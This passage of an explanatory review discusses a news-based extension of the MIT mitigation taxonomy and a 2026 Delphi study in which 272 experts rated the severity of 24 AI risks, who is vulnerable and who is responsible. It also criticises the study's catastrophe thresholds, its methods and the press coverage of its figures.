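Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) object in *When AI Fails, What Works?* that the mitigation taxonomy rests entirely on published literature, so it covers what people recommend. To find out what organisations do when something goes wrong, they used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to extract responses from 9,705 news articles in three collections of AI incidents. About 6,900 articles mentioned at least one response.

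Many responses had no obvious place in the original taxonomy, so they added four categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a product
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and government investigations
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation
- avoidance and denial, where an organisation rejects responsibility

They also added two subcategories to the existing categories, one for investigating incidents and one for training and support. In total, the number of subcategories rose 39%, from 23 to 32. The "67%" expansion they report is instead the 9,629 labels in new subcategories divided by the 14,365 in old ones.

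The objection is good, and the first three categories fill a gap. Denial is harder to justify, because Popchanovska and colleagues describe it as a way to limit liability rather than reduce harm, so it isn't a mitigation under the original definition. The extended taxonomy is better understood as a list of responses to incidents, and the paper doesn't test which of them work, despite its title. News articles are also a skewed sample, because a lawsuit is more likely to be reported than a quiet software fix.

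Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model for the step where the MIT team had trouble. GPT-5-mini is newer than the models the MIT team used, and a news article is usually much shorter than a government standard, so errors may have been rarer. Popchanovska and colleagues checked 300 classified texts by hand but don't report an accuracy rate.

### Use by other organisations

Their paper is evidence that outside researchers build on the project. The project has also been used in policy research. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the Initiative worked with CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, to map more than 1,000 AI governance documents to a set of taxonomies, including one of AI risks. People can use the mapping to see which risks laws and policies cover. CSET is a partner in the project rather than an independent user.

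Credo AI built a new set of controls on the mitigation taxonomy, which was itself based partly on the company's earlier work. Credo AI's Unified Control Framework was one of the 13 documents that the team drew on, and supplied 42 of the 831 mitigations.

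## How 272 experts ranked AI risks

The AI Risk Repository tells companies what could go wrong, but not what to deal with first. The number of entries on a risk doesn't show how urgent it is. Competitive dynamics between AI developers account for only 1% of the entries, yet the experts in the 2026 study placed them among the most severe risks. Saeri and colleagues, with Graham as second author, ran that study to rank the Domain Taxonomy's 24 risks by severity and to find out whom these risks threaten most and who should do the most about them.

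The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and may revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous or forceful participant to sway the group, though people may still move towards the average just because it is the average.

### Who took part

The team emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, posted a public self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed either two years in a relevant role, such as AI safety research or government AI policy, or three substantial research contributions. Based on their answers to screening questions, nearly everyone met the first condition and 84% met both.

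The panel had 272 people from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) completed all three rounds. Among those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, three were in Latin America and two in Africa. Only nine panelists worked at companies building the most advanced AI, while 102 worked at universities.

The team could track the response rate only for the first two routes, where they invited 826 people and 163 completed the survey. The other 109 or so, about 40% of the panel, presumably came through the public form or professional contacts.

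In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could explain them in writing. In October they saw charts of everyone's answers, the written reasons with names removed, and AI-generated summaries of those reasons. They could then change their ratings, and the team repeated the process in November. Some experts changed their minds, including one who raised their rating of schools' vulnerability from "minimal" to "high" after reading the other comments.

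For most questions, experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

### The severity question

For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. The scale described every level in ten areas of harm, including these three:

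| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
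| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Suppose an expert gives a risk 5 points for negligible harm, 15 for minor, 30 for substantial, 30 for severe and 20 for catastrophic. The expert is putting the chance of catastrophe at 20%. The mean severity is (5 × 1 + 15 × 2 + 30 × 3 + 30 × 4 + 20 × 5) / 100 = 3.45.

Another expert might give 55 points to substantial harm and 45 to severe harm. The mean severity is again 3.45, but this expert gives catastrophe no chance. Ranking risks by mean severity can therefore produce a different order from ranking them by the chance of catastrophe.

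Experts answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they are already doing but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team kept the second description short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, would anchor people's answers. They acknowledge that experts may have imagined quite different policies.

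### The most severe risks

These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual, in order:

| Risk | Experts in the area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
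| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The percentages are imprecise averages across experts, with 95% intervals of 15.1% to 27.5% for weapons and cyberattacks, 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralisation, 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics, and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information. The mean severities of these four risks are all between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means very little.

The ranking depends on the measure used. The experts gave AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones about a 17% chance of causing catastrophe, well above their estimate for false information, but this risk missed the top five because its mean severity was lower. Someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes should probably put it ahead of false information.

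The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks met that threshold: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). The environmental figure comes from the smallest group of raters.

Competitive dynamics fell by more than half with mitigations. One expert thought AI companies could make their race less intense fairly easily, for example by forming a jointly owned insurer that polices its members. Power centralisation fell less, and another expert argued that this risk would persist because the companies developing AI are also best placed to profit from it. Saeri and colleagues caution that a big fall doesn't necessarily mean a risk is easier to reduce, since risks that start higher have further to fall.

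### Problems with the ranking

Different experts rated different risks. If cybersecurity specialists are more pessimistic than privacy specialists, cyberattacks will rank higher than privacy risks even if the two are equally bad. The team avoided this problem in one question, which asked all 272 experts to choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most.

Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). If everyone had picked three risks at random, each risk would have got 12.5%, so the top five were popular but far from unanimous choices. Three of the five are also in the top five by severity, but overreliance on AI came eighth in this ranking and 20th by severity.

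The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes much of "weapons and cyberattacks", because it covers AI that can help with weapons development, cyberattacks, deception and persuasion, whether the harm comes from a malicious person or the AI system itself. The broadest item also came top in the 2024 survey of Australians, and breadth may have helped "dangerous capabilities" rank higher here as well.

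Some of the other risks are causes of harm rather than harms. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Slattery calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". Experts handled such risks inconsistently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its consequences belonged under other risks. Both approaches are reasonable, but mixing them makes the scores hard to compare.

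The team left one risk, AI welfare, out of the figures. This is the possibility that AI systems have interests that people should respect. The severity scale covered harm to people and institutions, so it was poorly suited to rating harm to an AI system. Some experts rated that harm anyway, while others rated the harm people might do by wrongly believing that AI systems can suffer. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low scores as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant.

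### Who is vulnerable and who is responsible

Experts also rated seven kinds of actor from 1 to 5 on vulnerability and responsibility. Vulnerability combined how exposed an actor is to a risk with how much harm it would suffer. Responsibility combined how much the actor should lead in addressing the risk, how able it is to do so, and how much it contributes to the harm.

AI users and members of the public affected by AI had median vulnerability scores of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. The public's responsibility scores were mostly 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots, scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, as did "governance actors" (governments, regulators and standards bodies). Companies that supply computing power and data were among the least vulnerable.

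The team counted experts as reaching consensus on one of these ratings if at least 90% answered within one point of the median and more than 60% chose the median itself. (The supplement gives the second figure as 50%.) With 50 experts and a median of 4, consensus would require at least 45 to answer 3, 4 or 5, and at least 31 to answer 4. Experts reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

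No such rule applied to severity. The experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, and there was no consensus that 18 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing one.

The three parts of responsibility can also belong to different actors. One expert rated governance actors "minimally responsible" for AI fraud because their job is to make others deal with it, much as a judge isn't responsible for the crimes that come to court. Another thought the companies deploying AI are mostly responsible for privacy, since they decide what data to collect and how long to keep it. The team didn't ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference, so readers can't use the scores to settle these disputes.

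The experts also rated 14 sectors of the economy and judged information, national security and finance the most vulnerable. Information companies are exposed to disinformation and privacy loss, armed forces to weapons and cyberattacks, and banks and insurers to fraud and attacks on their AI systems.

Saeri and colleagues point out that it is normal for the people vulnerable to a risk to differ from those responsible for preventing it. Airline passengers, for example, rely on manufacturers and regulators to prevent crashes, and mandatory standards and liability give those parties a reason to act. They argue that voluntary action won't be enough for AI, because it has few such rules and a developer who slows down to improve safety loses ground to competitors while everyone shares the benefit.

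This argument is plausible, but most of it comes from economics and the history of regulation rather than from the ratings. MIT's project page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, obscures this by attributing three "implications" to the experts: stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. Some experts called for regulation in their comments, but the team never asked the panel which measures would work or which governments should adopt.

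### What counts as a catastrophe

An outcome could count as catastrophic by killing more than a million people or by costing more than $100 billion. These are very different events, since $100 billion is about 0.1% of the world's annual economic output.

The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot with six experts because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage a year. The change left the scale with no level for a loss of $50 billion, and the new threshold may still have been too low. Some experts treated $100 billion over five years as $20 billion a year and concluded that AI-assisted scams and cyberattacks had already passed it. Another calculated that a million software engineers each losing a $100,000 salary for one year would count as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole was flourishing.

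Experts also didn't know whether to subtract AI's benefits, or the harm that would have happened without AI. Some probably counted all the harm in which AI played a part.

Part of the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, perhaps a large part, reflects the cost of ordinary cybercrime adding up over five years, so the figure is not a 21% chance of a million deaths. The results don't show how much of it comes from deaths and how much from financial losses, because the study asked about both in one question.

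This also weakens the comparison with other industries. The authors write that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and cite two sets of American dam-safety guidelines. Societies would not tolerate a dam with a 10% chance of killing a million people, but they already tolerate enormous losses from fraud.

The format of the question may have raised the figures too. Even with mitigations, the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may be inclined to put a few in each. One expert wondered how much bias was behind people's tendency to shift their estimates by round numbers like 5 or 10. A habit like this would matter most for small percentages and could push some risks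 over the 10% line.

### Why the 18 figures don't add up to one

The 18 risks aren't independent, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were to get an overall chance of catastrophe. For example, a single AI-assisted attack on a power grid could count under dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and security vulnerabilities. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%.

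If the risks overlapped completely, the overall chance would be no higher than 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. The panel's averages are therefore compatible with a very wide range of overall probabilities, and the team didn't ask the experts to estimate one. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against combining the figures.

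### Specialists and forecasters

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people who specialise in one risk may be especially worried about it. They also cite research in which subject experts gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

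They chose specialists anyway because comparing 24 technical risks requires knowledge that general forecasters lack. This is a good reason to ask specialists how a risk might unfold, but a weaker reason to rely on their probabilities. Specialists could have written explanations for forecasters to read before estimating the probabilities.

In the forecasting tournaments that the authors cite, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is at least 60 times as high. Different definitions of catastrophe could explain most of the gap, since one of those tournaments required 800 million deaths and had no alternative threshold for financial losses. The comparison neither supports the panel's figures nor shows that they are wrong.

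The authors also say their results are consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. They cite a question on Metaculus, a forecasting website, about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is weak support, because a thousand deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, and a factor of ten would cover both 2% and 20%.

Concern about AI extends beyond panels like this one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. This doesn't confirm the panel's probabilities, because someone can want a slowdown without thinking that catastrophe has a 10% chance.

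### Funding

Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study. According to MIT, the bank looked over the study's design but had no say in how the team gathered and analysed the answers, what it concluded from them or how it presented the results. Two bank employees also took part as experts, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

Two people out of 272 could hardly have produced the finding that developers and governments are mainly responsible for the risks, though a bank that uses other companies' AI might welcome it. One would expect that finding from a panel of mostly academics and policy specialists. The review of the design deserves more attention, because the wording of a question can affect every answer, but nothing suggests that the bank asked for changes that favoured it.

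### Reception

As of early December 2026, MIT FutureTech still listed the study only as a preprint. Most of the public response has been news coverage, some of which misreported the numbers.

Experts gave an average probability of 21.5% to a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) misreports that average as one in five scientists thinking AI could develop such capabilities.

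InternetUA's *Axios назвало найбільший страх розробників ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of an article by the American news site Axios, makes a more serious mistake that would leave readers thinking the experts were much less worried than they were. It presents the 12% estimates for dangerous capabilities and for weapons as accounting for existing safety measures, and the figures above 20% as the risk without them. The 12% estimates were actually for a world that makes additional efforts, and the figures above 20% were for the path the world was already on.

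The University of Queensland also simplified the results. Its announcement lists governance failure among the experts' top priorities, but that risk was not in the top five for either severity or concern.

Detailed criticism has been scarcer. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the findings on the EA Forum in June. The copy on LessWrong, where people often argue at length about the probability of an AI catastrophe, received 14 points and no comments.
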